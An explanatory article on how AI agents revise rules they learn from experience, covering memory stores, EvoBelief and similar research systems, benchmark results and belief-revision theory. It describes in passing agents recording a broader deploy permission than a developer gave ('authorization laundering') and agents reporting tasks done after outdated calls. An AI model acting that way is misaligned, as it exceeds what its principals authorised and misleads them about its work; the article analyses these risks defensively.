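# How AI agents can revise the rules they learn from experience without treating them as permission to act

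## What is a revocable learned rule, and what does it mean for it to lack authority?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they normally stay fixed once people start using the model. The agent also has instructions from developers and users, programs it may call and, in more and more products, a memory, which holds whatever the agent keeps from one task to the next.

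An agent without memory starts every session from nothing. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Every Monday it reads the same introductory file again and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. With a memory it can write down on Friday that the fix failed, and find the note on Monday. Du puts the loop into two equations:

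$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent gets an input $x_t$, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. The function $R$ retrieves whatever is relevant to that input from the memory $M_t$. The model $\pi_\theta$ picks an action $a_t$ based on the input, the retrieved text and its current goals $g_t$. Then $U$ updates the memory using the outcome $o_t$ and any score $r_t$. Besides adding entries, a good $U$ merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. Because what the agent stores affects its later actions, and those actions affect what it stores next, Du warns that one bad entry can corrupt the memory for many steps.

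Retrieval can be crude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the coding agent Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes at the start of every session. Larger stores need search, in which the software turns each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fetches the entries closest in meaning to the current input. Either way, the retrieved text enters the context window, the text that the model reads before it responds. A note the agent wrote last month can therefore appear beside an order the user typed a minute ago.

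Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to correct an installation guide. The agent makes the correction and asks whether to deploy it (put it live). The developer replies, "go ahead, no need to check with me". The agent deploys it, the build (the automated process that assembles and tests the project) passes, and the agent writes a lesson for next time. It could write that documentation changes do not break the build, or that it is allowed to deploy them without asking. Both lessons seem to follow from the same episode, and both could end up in the same file.

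Agents have kept notes of this sort for only a few years. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents wrote a short critique of each failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again, with no change to the model's weights. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons across tasks as a list of general rules that the model could add to, edit and vote up or down.

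*Learning a Rule Bank to Revise 3D CT Reports with Independent Evidence* (2026) names ReasoningBank, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE among their successors. These research systems keep updating their stored strategies as the agent finishes tasks. Commercial coding agents use the idea too. Claude Code writes notes on build commands, debugging and the user's preferences unless the user turns this off. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) describes a store of facts about a single repository (one project's code and its history), and each fact expires after 28 days. OpenAI's *Memories* lists separate settings in its coding agent Codex for whether a session can add to the memory and whether later sessions can read from it.

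*Admitted Is Not Effective* (2026) studies a pipeline of coding agents that periodically revises its own working rules. The pipeline started with 36 rules that people had written. After ten rounds of revision, the researchers sorted 48 rules added since then: 23 gave general advice, 23 concerned a particular project and 2 concerned Python.

### Why agents keep their lessons as text

An agent could also learn through more training, as the model first did, but Zhao and colleagues gave practical reasons against it. Training on many interactions is expensive and requires access to the weights, which the companies behind some of the strongest models don't release. Tuning a model for one job can also make it worse at others.

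That last problem is much older than agents. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) defines continual learning as the study of how a model can keep acquiring knowledge while retaining what it has already learned. The long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks after the model trains on later ones. It happens because tasks share weights, so an update that reduces error on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks relied on. *Position* (2026), a paper on modular memory for agents, traces the finding back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and adds that frequent updates can also make training unstable and gradually reduce the model's ability to learn anything new. Researchers call the underlying trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma, because improving a model's ability to learn new things (plasticity) tends to reduce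 its ability to retain old ones (stability), and vice versa. Most builders of agents have avoided the problem by freezing the model and letting only the memory change.

If a rule may turn out to be wrong, a better reason to store it as text is that people can take it back. Somebody can find the line about documentation changes, check when and on what grounds the agent wrote it, and delete it without changing the rest of the file. Training spreads a lesson across a great many weights that also serve other behaviour, and nobody can say which values to restore. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to locate the scope of what the model learned, and makes expiry dates, deletion and provenance (the record of where an item came from) much harder to manage than in an external store. Training the model on the opposite lesson is a poor remedy,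 since even a successful edit of one fact can damage unrelated abilities. Restoring an older copy of the model works, but it discards everything the model has learned since.

Storing a lesson in the model's weights does have advantages, since the lesson then needs no retrieval step and may carry over to cases unlike the one that taught it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends weights for knowledge that is stable, frequently used and well tested. After one deployment, "Documentation changes do not break the build" does not meet those criteria.

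Text does not remove the dilemma either. An old record can fall so low in the search results that the agent never sees it, even though nobody deleted it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower loss called semantic drift. Each time an agent summarises its own memory, it may distort the contents a little, and the distortions add up. Du gives the example of an instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, which survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third.

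Even a perfectly preserved record can do harm if the world has changed since it was made. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents the same final tasks under three conditions, using a software service with incomplete documentation. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded in 63% of tasks, and agents whose experience still held succeeded in all of them. When the service had changed since the agents gained their experience, they succeeded in only 23%. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% of tasks. In one case, an agent kept writing "attendees" although the definition it had been given specified "guests". The service accepted the outdated calls, and the agents told their users that the job was done. The researchers changed the service on purpose, so the figures show how much outdated experience reduces success after a change, but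 not how often this happens in ordinary work.

### What can happen to a rule

A learned rule is a lesson that the agent draws from its own experience, stored outside the weights, that links a condition to a prediction or a recommended action. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, write the predictive sort in a form that is easy to test:

$$H := (C \land A \Rightarrow Y)$$

A learned rule has the form "when condition *C* holds, taking action *A* should produce the observable result *Y*." For the documentation rule, *C* is that a change touches only documentation, *A* is running the build, and *Y* is a pass. The rule's scope is the set of conditions under which it should apply. The system also keeps an evidence record, which lists the observations for and against the rule. So far, this record contains one passing build.

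A learned rule is revocable if people or later evidence can change its standing without anyone having to rebuild the agent. Five operations cover most of the ways researchers and products do this. The terms for them draw partly on philosophers' theories of belief revision and on the amendment and repeal of laws.

To *challenge* a rule is to record a reason to doubt it. For example, a reviewer notices that the installation guide contains code samples, which the build compiles, and attaches that observation to the rule. The challenge triggers a review, and the rule does not change until the review reaches a result.

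To *narrow* a rule is to add a condition or an exception that reduces its scope. When a change to one of the code samples breaks the build, the agent rewrites the rule to cover only documentation changes that don't change code samples. Wang and colleagues narrow a rule to the scope that its remaining evidence supports.

To *supersede* a rule is to replace it with a newer one and record which replaced which. For example, when the team gives the documentation its own build that fails on dead links, a new rule about links replaces the old rule and includes a pointer to it. A commercial code editor already has a similar feature. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that the agent can downvote an outdated memory and store a corrected one.

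*Demoting* a rule suspends its influence but keeps its evidence, so that later support can restore the rule. If the team switches to a new build tool, for example, every passing build on record comes from the old one, so the system sets the rule aside until documentation changes have passed under the new tool. *EvoBelief* demotes a rule that, even after narrowing, no longer has the amount of evidence it needed to enter use.

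To *retire* a rule is to withdraw it from use, normally keeping its text and evidence in an archive. For example, if the documentation moves to a separate website that the build never touches, a rule about the documentation and the build has nothing left to predict and can be archived. *SkillCycle* (2026) describes a retirement in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. A rule about fetching two objects in turn came up for review after the agent broke it by picking up a tissue box it had already delivered. Test runs with the rule had produced nine successes, compared with 15 in the control runs. A language model reviewed these figures and chose to drop the rule, and the software marked it inactive and left its text in the archive.

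Soft revocation means marking a record as no longer valid instead of deleting it. Users may not expect this. When someone asks the agent in VS Code to forget a memory stored in the cloud, the agent only downvotes it, and permanently deleting it takes a separate step in the settings on GitHub. Keeping the text lets people reverse a mistaken revocation and find out later why the agent acted as it did, but the agent might still read it.

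### Influence and permission

The five operations change what an agent predicts and proposes, but they don't change what it is allowed to do. The two lessons from the installation guide show why.

"Documentation changes do not break the build" is a claim about the world that builds can support or refute, and a hundred passing builds support it better than one does. No number of passing builds can make "I may deploy documentation changes without asking" true. It becomes true when someone entitled to decide grants the permission, and it stops being true when that person withdraws it. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agent memory, draws on the philosopher John Searle's classification of speech acts and treats a permission as a declaration, which changes the situation by being issued, as when a chair declares a meeting open.

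A learned rule can be true without giving the agent permission to act, and vice versa. Documentation changes may never have broken the build, but the company may still want a person to look at each deployment, because a wrong sentence in an installation guide can cause a customer to lose data without failing a test. Or the developer may know that these changes sometimes break the build, accept that, and let the agent deploy anyway.

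In the example, the developer had the authority to approve the change at hand and did so. The developer did not say whether the approval also covered next week's change or every documentation change from then on, and the passing build cannot settle that. If the agent records the broader approval, it records a permission that nobody gave. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) uses experiments to trace how this error enters memory.

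A rule's *influence* is its effect on what the agent predicts, plans or proposes. *Execution authority* is permission to produce an effect in the world, which a principal (the user, operator or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts) grants and the surrounding system enforces. A learned rule that lacks authority may have as much influence as its evidence supports, but it carries no execution authority. Because of the documentation rule, an agent may expect the build to pass, put deployment first in its plan and propose to deploy at once. A permission check outside the agent's control then allows or refuses the proposal by comparing it with the effect ceiling, the largest set of effects that a principal has authorised. In Du's equations, the rule sits in $M_t$ and helps to select $a_t$, but neither equation has a term for whether $a_t$ is carried out.

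Coding products already make this distinction. In Claude Code, a user or administrator can set a tool to deny, ask or allow. The software looks for a match in that order and stops at the first, so a denial always overrides an allowance. Anthropic states that the software, not the model, enforces these settings, and that written instructions affect what Claude tries to do but not what the software allows. It describes the agent's own notes, and even the instruction file that the user writes, as "context, not enforced configuration". OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which the operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, typically the current workspace, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

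If the agent's notes contain the line "deploy documentation without asking" and the user has set the deploy command to "ask", the prompt still appears. But this protection depends on the settings. If the user has allowed the deploy command for all purposes, the note can determine whether the agent asks first. The same is true when the agent does its own checking and no software enforces it. A note that has no authority can therefore still influence the agent and do a good deal of damage when the settings are permissive.

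The research literature makes this distinction harder to follow by using "authority" for both influence over an agent's reasoning and the right to act. In *EvoBelief*, Wang and colleagues define it as permission for a learned claim to guide a later prediction or plan. This is influence, so even a rule with full authority has no right to deploy anything. In *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), the word concerns the right to act: a memory that lacks endorsement may stay as context, but it cannot authorise a protected action without the user's approval. *SAFE-Mem* uses a single scale that runs from description through attribute, preference and rule up to permission. A principal's own words can reach the level of permission, while a sentence from an outside document stays at description. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define authority as what permits a stored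 item to influence an action, which could mean either. Revoking a rule's authority may therefore mean in one paper that the agent stops relying on a prediction, and in another that it loses the right to spend somebody's money.

An agent can properly use evidence to seek permission from its principal. For example, an agent that has seen forty documentation changes pass can show the developer the record and ask for standing permission to deploy such changes. If the developer agrees, the permission comes from the developer, who can limit it or end it later without disputing any of the build results.

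## How does a lesson become a rule, and what makes the agent narrow, replace or retire it?

One passing build is weak evidence for the documentation rule, yet self-improving agents often save a lesson from a single episode straight to memory, where it can affect the next task. A more careful system needs criteria for when the evidence is good enough to let a lesson influence the agent, and for when to reverse that decision. EvoBelief, which Wang and colleagues built at Amazon and Tulane University, specifies both in enough detail to follow one rule from start to finish.

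### From an outcome to a testable claim

EvoBelief keeps two sets of beliefs. One describes the current situation, such as where objects are and how much of the task is done, and the software clears it after each episode (one attempt at one task). The other describes how the environment responds to actions. It starts empty and carries over from task to task, while the model's weights stay fixed.

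The language model predicts the outcome of each action before the agent takes it. A new hypothesis can arise when the outcome contradicts the prediction, or when the agent lacks knowledge that would change what it does next. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a chemistry agent that expects a compound to be stable up to 120 °C, heats it to 100 °C and finds that it has decomposed. The temperature may have caused the decomposition, but so may the heating time or the vessel. EvoBelief can keep all three hypotheses until later evidence distinguishes between them.

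Each hypothesis has a condition, an action, an outcome and a recipe for testing it. It may refer to a general role, such as "the sample", which a particular object fills each time. Wang and colleagues call this a binding. A hypothesis about one compound extends to other compounds only once there is evidence from them. In the documentation rule, the role is "a documentation file" and its first binding is the installation guide.

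Evidence can come from ordinary tasks that happen to test a hypothesis, or from experiments. Experiments use actions that the agent could have used for its task, so EvoBelief runs one only if at least two plausible outcomes would lead to different next steps, no existing rule answers the question, and the agent can set the experiment up. Before the experiment starts, the software fixes which results would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. Otherwise, a language model could explain away results that contradict almost any hypothesis, for instance by reclassifying a documentation change that broke the build as some other kind of change.

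Each test of a hypothesis yields support, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A result is inconclusive if the required condition never clearly held, or if the outcome was missing or ambiguous. It then counts neither for nor against the hypothesis. Inconclusive results are common. Across four runs on the ALFWorld household tasks, learned rules changed 1,115 decisions. The next observation fully confirmed the prediction in 907 cases. In 199 others, the agent reached a container as predicted but found it closed, so it could not check the rule's prediction about the contents. In the remaining nine, the environment rejected the action.

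Wang and colleagues report that an early version of EvoBelief retired a correct rule because it treated a missing result as a refutation. The agent was working in DiscoveryWorld, a simulated science laboratory, where it had to find out which soil nutrients make a seed grow. It retired the rule when nothing grew on a patch of soil, but growth also needs a seed, and the agent could not see whether there was one. Because of this fault and two others, the early version completed none of its six tasks. In the revised version, a lack of growth counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited for a preset time. During the final tests, this requirement kept the agent from counting 35 observations that the early version would have treated as counterexamples.

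### When a hypothesis may guide the agent

A hypothesis has no influence on ordinary decisions until it meets a commitment condition:

$$\text{Commit}(H) \iff N_{\text{ep}}(S) \ge \tau_{\text{ep}} \ \land\ N_{\text{bind}}(S) \ge \tau_{\text{bind}} \ \land\ N_{\text{test}}(S) \ge \tau_{\text{test}}$$

$S$ is the set of supporting observations. The three counts are the numbers of distinct episodes, bindings and independent tests in $S$, and each $\tau$ is a minimum that Wang and colleagues chose before running any benchmark. For rules that carry over between episodes, they require support from at least two episodes and two bindings, with at least one supporting observation independent of any decision the hypothesis influenced. They give no separate number for $\tau_{\text{test}}$. In DiscoveryWorld, where each task is a single long episode, a hypothesis must pass one test on a held-out case,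 with its prediction recorded in advance.

Two is a low threshold, but a second episode helps rule out a temporary circumstance, and a second binding helps rule out something peculiar to one object. The system counts all the measurements from one experimental design as a single test, so fifty favorable lines in one build log are still one result. In one run in ScienceWorld, another simulated laboratory, ordinary tasks produced 4,031 supporting records, and the run ended with 36 validated rules.

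In one ALFWorld run, the agent formed a rule about cooling food while handling bread in task 74. The rule was that an object cools only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge. It held for lettuce in task 76. In task 79 the agent had to cool a mug. It followed the rule, went to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. A control agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, saw that nothing happened, and did not recover within the limit of 50 decisions.

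The event that suggested a rule is not enough to give the rule influence, because the model wrote the hypothesis to fit that event. After the first passing build, an agent could propose that documentation changes pass, that changes of under ten lines pass, or that builds pass on Tuesdays. All three fit that build, but it did not test any of them. A later build of a long documentation change on a Thursday would help distinguish them, because only the first hypothesis predicts that it will pass. If all the rival hypotheses predict an outcome, EvoBelief does not count it as support for any of them.

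If successes that come from using a rule counted as support for it, a mediocre rule could gain support simply because the agent used it often. An agent that follows the cooling rule always opens the fridge first, so it cannot learn from its successes whether the fridge had to be open. A rule can also determine which cases the agent meets. If the documentation rule leads an agent to send small edits straight to the build and check larger ones by hand first, the builds will mostly pass, but the passes will be weak evidence about documentation changes in general.

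EvoBelief therefore records a success caused by a rule but does not treat it as new independent support. Failures during use count against the rule. As a result, a rule that has worked for months may have little more independent support on record than one that entered use yesterday. A later success can still count as independent support if it comes from a build that would have run anyway, on a change the rule did not shape.

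### How a rule loses influence

When a counterexample arrives, EvoBelief narrows the rule, then rechecks the commitment condition using only the evidence that remains. If the condition still holds, the narrower rule stays in use. If not, EvoBelief demotes the rule until new support arrives. It retires a rule only when repeated counterexamples have left it with no supporting evidence.

This last condition can hold even though the software only adds to the evidence record. In the MiniGrid experiments (described below), EvoBelief divides the record into periods. Two refutations in different episodes open a new period, and support from before that point no longer counts towards the commitment condition. The old entries stay on record, so people can still see why the rule once had influence.

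The documentation rule can go through the whole cycle in a few sessions. The events and numbers in this table are invented.

| Session | What happens | Result | Standing of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent corrects the installation guide and the build passes | Suggests the rule | Hypothesis, no influence |
| 2 | A change to the FAQ page passes | Support | Hypothesis, one supporting session and file |
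| 3 | The build server crashes during a change to the tutorial | Inconclusive | No change |
| 4 | A change to the release notes passes | Support | In use, with two sessions and two files |
| 5 | A change to the API reference breaks the build | Counterexample | Narrowed to hand-written pages |
| 6 and 7 | The team adds a check for dead links, and changes to two hand-written pages fail | Two counterexamples | Retired |
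| 8 and 9 | Changes to two pages with working links pass | Support for a new rule | Successor in use |

The API reference in session 5 is a page generated from comments in the code. The build regenerates the page and stops if the result differs from the stored copy. The agent had edited the stored copy by hand, so the build stopped. At first, there are two plausible explanations: any change to this page breaks the build, or only a hand edit does. The agent can test them by changing a comment, running the generator and starting the build. The build should fail under the first explanation and pass under the second, so a pass rules out the first.

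After narrowing, the rule covers changes to hand-written documentation pages. The FAQ page and the release notes are both hand-written, so both supporting results fall within the new scope and the rule stays in use. If a program had generated the release notes from the project's history, only the FAQ result would have supported the narrowed rule, and EvoBelief would have demoted the rule until another hand-written page passed in a later session.

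The failure in session 6 might have come from something odd about one page. The failure in session 7 makes it more likely that the build changed, and the passes from sessions 2 and 4 no longer count because they came from a build that did not check links. The two failures suggest a new rule: changes to hand-written pages pass when all their links work. Like any new hypothesis, this rule starts without influence and needs results of its own. Once it enters use, the system records that it replaced the old rule.

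None of these results changes whether the agent may deploy without asking.

### How EvoBelief performed

Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a control agent that used the same language model and made the same kind of predictions, but had no learned rules. Each agent attempted 134 ALFWorld tasks once. With Claude Haiku 4.5, EvoBelief solved 66.4% of them and the control solved 42.5%. EvoBelief solved 34 tasks that the control failed, and failed two that the control solved. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief solved 76.1% and the control 44.8%. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

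The advantage shrank when both agents could also look up what had happened after similar actions in earlier tasks. It fell from 23.9 to 11.2 percentage points with Haiku and from 31.3 to 21.6 with GPT-5.4, so explicit rules and plain records of past events provide some of the same benefit. WorldEvolver, a competing system that also updates its picture of the environment, came closer to EvoBelief, scoring 72.4% against 76.9% with GPT-5.4 and access to past events. That difference could be due to chance.

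ALFWorld provides little evidence about revision because its rules stay the same throughout. In the Haiku run without access to past events, EvoBelief formed 12 hypotheses, validated ten of them and recorded only two retirements. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from applying useful rules.

MiniGrid is a better test of revision. The agent moves around a small grid of two rooms, opens a locked door with one of three keys and lifts a box in the far room. After episode 20 of 40, the blue key stops working and the green key starts working, without notice. Two of the three versions add another hidden rule. In one, the box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty. In the other, the key unlocks the door, but the agent must then open it with empty hands.

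| MiniGrid version | Control before / after | EvoBelief before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Door must be shut to lift the box | 0% / 0% | 61.7% / 95.0% |
| Door opens in two stages | 1.7% / 0% | 78.3% / 81.7% |
| No further hidden rule | 48.3% / 50.0% | 83.3% / 78.3% |

In the first two versions, EvoBelief succeeded more often after the switch than before it, partly because it had spent many early episodes on experiments and could reuse what it had learned about the box and the door. The control scored near zero, but Wang and colleagues designed these versions to require a step that the model does not expect, and an episode allows only 24 actions, too few to find that step by luck. The version without a further hidden rule gives a more modest estimate of EvoBelief's lead, about 30 percentage points.

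One EvoBelief trace follows the door rule through the switch. In episode 5, the agent validated a rule that the blue key opens the door, then retired it within three decisions because the rule didn't account for whether the door was locked. A more specific rule replaced it in episode 6 and worked until episode 20. That rule's failures at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22 opened a new period of evidence. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, using experiments and its ordinary predictions, and an experiment in episode 26 validated the rule for the green key. The outdated rule did harm in two episodes, and replacing it took about four more.

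These comparisons test the whole system, including its experiments and planning software, so they cannot isolate the effect of revision. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of EvoBelief and tested it on MiniGrid. Removing either the learned rules or the experiments reduced success from 79.2% to 0.4%. On another set of episodes, a version that formed and tested rules but never acted on plans made from them reached 57.1%, compared with 69.6% for the full system. Its experiments alone often took the agent most of the way to the box.

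Removing the commitment condition made almost no difference. When a rule could guide the agent after its first supporting result, the agent reached 68.3%, which Wang and colleagues report as a null result. In MiniGrid the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a second observation adds little. It would probably add more in a project where builds sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, but this has not been shown. An agent that kept trusting the blue key would presumably have done badly after episode 20, but the experiments did not measure how badly, because no variant kept the rules in use with narrowing and retirement switched off.

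In DiscoveryWorld's Reactor Lab, the agent has to find an equation that links a property of a crystal to the frequency at which a reactor activates. EvoBelief's software fits several candidate equations to the agent's measurements, records what each predicts for a new crystal, and discards any that predict wrongly. In one task it predicted 6,172.69 Hz and the reactor activated at 6,173 Hz. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed ten of 12 tasks at the normal level and seven of 12 at the harder one, while three other agents completed none. The equation-fitting software, which the other agents did not have, may explain part of that difference. On the nutrient task, EvoBelief completed nine of 12 at the normal level, where the best competitor completed six, and ten of 12 at the harder level, where the best competitor completed nine. Chance could explain those gaps.

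### Looking for exceptions in advance

EvoBelief discovered that the blue key had stopped working when the agent tried it. A failed attempt is harmless in a two-room grid, but a company may not want to learn about generated documentation files from a broken build. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called falsification-gated self-evolution, which searches for exceptions before a lesson enters memory.

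The researchers first let an agent write lessons freely and measured how those lessons affected other tasks. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Narrowing a harmful lesson often reduced the harm while keeping the benefit.

In their design, each lesson states when it applies, how behaviour should change, what effect to expect and how software can check the result. The system applies the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of test cases. By default, eight are cases where the lesson should help, 16 try to expose exceptions, and 16 are tasks that the agent already solves. For the documentation rule, a good test for exceptions would be a change to the generated API reference. The lesson enters memory only if

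$$\hat{G} \ge 0.03 \ \land\ \hat{P}_{\text{fail}} \le 0.05 \ \land\ \hat{D}_{\text{reg}} \le 0.01$$

where $\hat{G}$ is the average improvement on the first set, $\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}$ the share of failures on the second, and $\hat{D}_{\text{reg}}$ the average loss on the third, all on a scale from 0 to 1. If a lesson helps but fails in one identifiable kind of case, the system narrows it once and tests it again. It rejects a lesson that still fails.

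In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons entered memory. Another 101 helped enough on the first set of cases but failed overall, with an average failure rate of 22.8% on the tests for exceptions. A system that checked only whether a lesson helped would have stored those 101 too. When Tang and colleagues left out the tests for exceptions, the share of harmful lessons in memory rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the software checks with a language model's judgement lowered average completion on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, from 78.8% to 74.1%. Leaving out the narrowing step lowered it to 75.4%. This is more direct evidence for narrowing than the EvoBelief experiments provide, although it concerns lessons that have not yet entered use.

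Sixteen test cases, however, cannot establish that a lesson fails less than 5% of the time. If each case counts once, a single failure gives a rate of 6.25% and blocks the lesson. A lesson that passes all 16 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 cases without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of their gate, which compares confidence bounds with the limits instead of the measured averages, but that version needs far more cases than the default.

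Advance testing also works only where software can check the outcome, and only for exceptions that the test cases include. It cannot cover a check for dead links that the team adds next month. To handle later changes, the design keeps a running score of violations and stops retrieving a lesson when the score exceeds a threshold. Removing this monitoring lowered performance on AppWorld by 1.6 percentage points, roughly the margin of error of the main result, though a benchmark with stable rules has few changes for it to detect.

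### How much evidence it takes to retire a rule

*SkillCycle* uses written rules to train an agent until it can work without them. A rule that once helped may become redundant or misleading as the model improves, which is another reason to retire it, even if it is still true. The system periodically freezes the model and tests proposed rule changes by running the same tasks with and without them.

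A system can retire a rule on thin evidence. The rule about fetching two objects was retired after nine successes with it and 15 without it. These came from three random seeds (repetitions with different random choices), with 4 successes with the rule and 8 without it in the first, 3 and 4 in the second, and 2 and 3 in the third. If the rule made no difference and each success was equally likely to occur with or without it, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would still occur about 31% of the time. All three seeds had more successes without the rule, but chance alone would make all three agree a quarter of the time. *SkillCycle* does not report the number of attempts with and without the rule, or the number of tasks on which the outcomes differed. Because the tasks were matched, those figures could strengthen the case against the rule. The rule may well have been harmful, but the published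 numbers do not establish that.

It is also unclear what was wrong with the rule, because the agent had broken it in the failed attempt under review. The rule might have been bad advice, or the agent might have misread good advice. In some places the rule had made a sensible action more likely. The language model that reviewed the case was instructed to put repeated results on whole tasks above such local effects, and to prefer dropping a rule if nobody could isolate its benefit.

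Retiring a rule on weak evidence can be reasonable, because a harmful rule does damage on every task while it stays in use, and a rule retired by mistake is easy to restore from the archive. But the software no longer selects archived rules, so they gather no new results, and a rule retired by mistake may never return. A demoted rule in EvoBelief has a better chance of returning, because ordinary tasks can still supply evidence for it.

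Accepting changes on weak evidence is riskier. In another *SkillCycle* test, two of ten proposed changes passed. One turned seven failures into successes and five successes into failures, and the other had seven gains and three losses, each over 48 matched runs. A change with no real effect would produce a split at least that uneven about 77% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second. *SkillCycle* states that its tests do not require statistical significance. It does test the combined set of rules again before adopting it, and when the system dropped the rule about two objects, the resulting set failed that later test.

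*PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) uses a much simpler method. It stores each rule under an exact combination of condition codes, such as the destination and speed of a shipment, and gives it a confidence that starts at 1. A failure halves the confidence, a success adds 0.25, and *PRECEPT* invalidates the rule after two failures. A rule that fails once from full confidence therefore needs two successes to recover. These successes come from using the rule, a kind of result that EvoBelief sets aside.

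A threshold of two failures lets an agent drop an outdated rule quickly. Shahmansoori reports a gain of 55 percentage points in recovery after the environment changed (p = 0.031), though this result is again for a complete system with many other parts. With the same threshold, an agent can also discard a good rule if the environment is noisy. If one build in ten fails for reasons unrelated to the change, such as a lost network connection, and nothing resets the count, the documentation rule will reach two failures after about 20 builds on average, even if it is correct.

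EvoBelief would have similar trouble if it could not recognise such failures as inconclusive. Wang and colleagues say that unpredictable environments call for statistical tests instead of fixed counts. Under such a test, two failures in 20 builds would be no reason to doubt the rule, because that is this project's normal failure rate. The agent would have good reason to review the rule after six or more failures, which would occur only about 1% of the time if nothing had changed.

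## What do older theories of rule revision say?

Counting failures can show an agent when to doubt the documentation rule. The agent must then work out how much of the rule it can keep, and what else it believed only because of the rule. Computer scientists, logicians, philosophers and legal theorists studied both problems for decades before language models existed, and their theories define several of the five operations exactly.

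### Withdrawing what rested on a rule

If an agent's only reason to expect tomorrow's change to pass is the documentation rule, it should drop that expectation when it drops the rule. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that tracks these dependencies, which he called a truth maintenance system. It stores each belief as a node with its justifications, which record the other beliefs that support it. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications currently holds, and "out" if none does. A belief that is out may still be true, but nothing in the program currently supports it.

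Three nodes are enough to show how this works:

- A: Documentation changes do not break the build.
- B: Tomorrow's change touches only documentation.
- C: Tomorrow's change will pass the build.

C has a justification that requires both A and B.

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the rule | in | in | in |
| The agent withdraws the rule | out | in | out |
| The agent withdraws the rule, but a trial build of the change has passed | out | in | in |

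The trial build gives C a second justification that does not depend on A. Withdrawing a belief therefore removes only conclusions that have no other support. The program keeps nodes that are out, along with their justifications, so if A comes back in, C does too. Demotion works the same way.

A justification can also require a node to be out. Suppose C's justification requires the node "tomorrow's change edits a generated page" to be out. The agent then expects a pass by default, but drops that expectation if it learns that the change edits the API reference. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because adding one belief can remove another.

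This system does not let beliefs support only each other. For example, an agent might believe that a page is hand-written because changes to it pass, and that changes to it pass because it is hand-written. The system accepts neither belief unless one of them has support from outside the circle. EvoBelief has a similar safeguard, which is not to count a success as new support for a rule if the rule caused that success.

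Suppose a program assumes the rule that a change breaks the build only if it touches code, and also assumes that tomorrow's change touches no code. It concludes that tomorrow's change won't break the build. If the build breaks, the program traces the justifications for its conclusion back to these two assumptions and withdraws one of them. This narrows the search, but it doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The rule may be false, or the change may have touched some code.

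Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system, published in 1986, lets an agent put off the choice. It labels each belief with every minimal set of assumptions that would support it. After the failure, it records that A and B cannot both hold, and the agent can keep reasoning about both possibilities side by side. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

Both systems need someone to supply the justifications, and an agent's notes seldom record which entries depend on which. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to recover these links from an agent's history. Their system, StateGraph, tests whether a stored conclusion would still hold if a suspected premise were no longer valid. It withdraws the conclusion only if it would not hold and no independent support remains.

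Truth maintenance also has no degrees of support. A rule supported by one passing build has the same "in" status as a rule supported by a hundred, so an agent that learns from noisy results needs separate criteria for what counts as a justification.

### Giving up a belief at the least cost

Logicians instead asked what any reasonable change of belief must look like, whatever program carries it out. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had studied changes to legal codes, where repealing one provision achieves little if the remaining ones still imply it. With Peter Gärdenfors, they turned this work into a general theory, now called AGM after their initials. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) describes how to contract a theory so that it no longer implies a given statement, and how to revise it to take in a new one.

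AGM represents what an agent believes as a belief set $K$, which contains every logical consequence of its own members. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, this is an idealisation, because nobody actually holds all the consequences of their beliefs. There are three operations on $K$. *Expansion* adds a statement $p$, along with everything that now follows, and removes nothing:

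$$K + p = Cn(K \cup \{p\})$$

where $Cn$ stands for "all the logical consequences of". *Contraction*, written $K \div p$, removes $p$ and whatever else must go so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. *Revision*, written $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes enough to keep the result consistent. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

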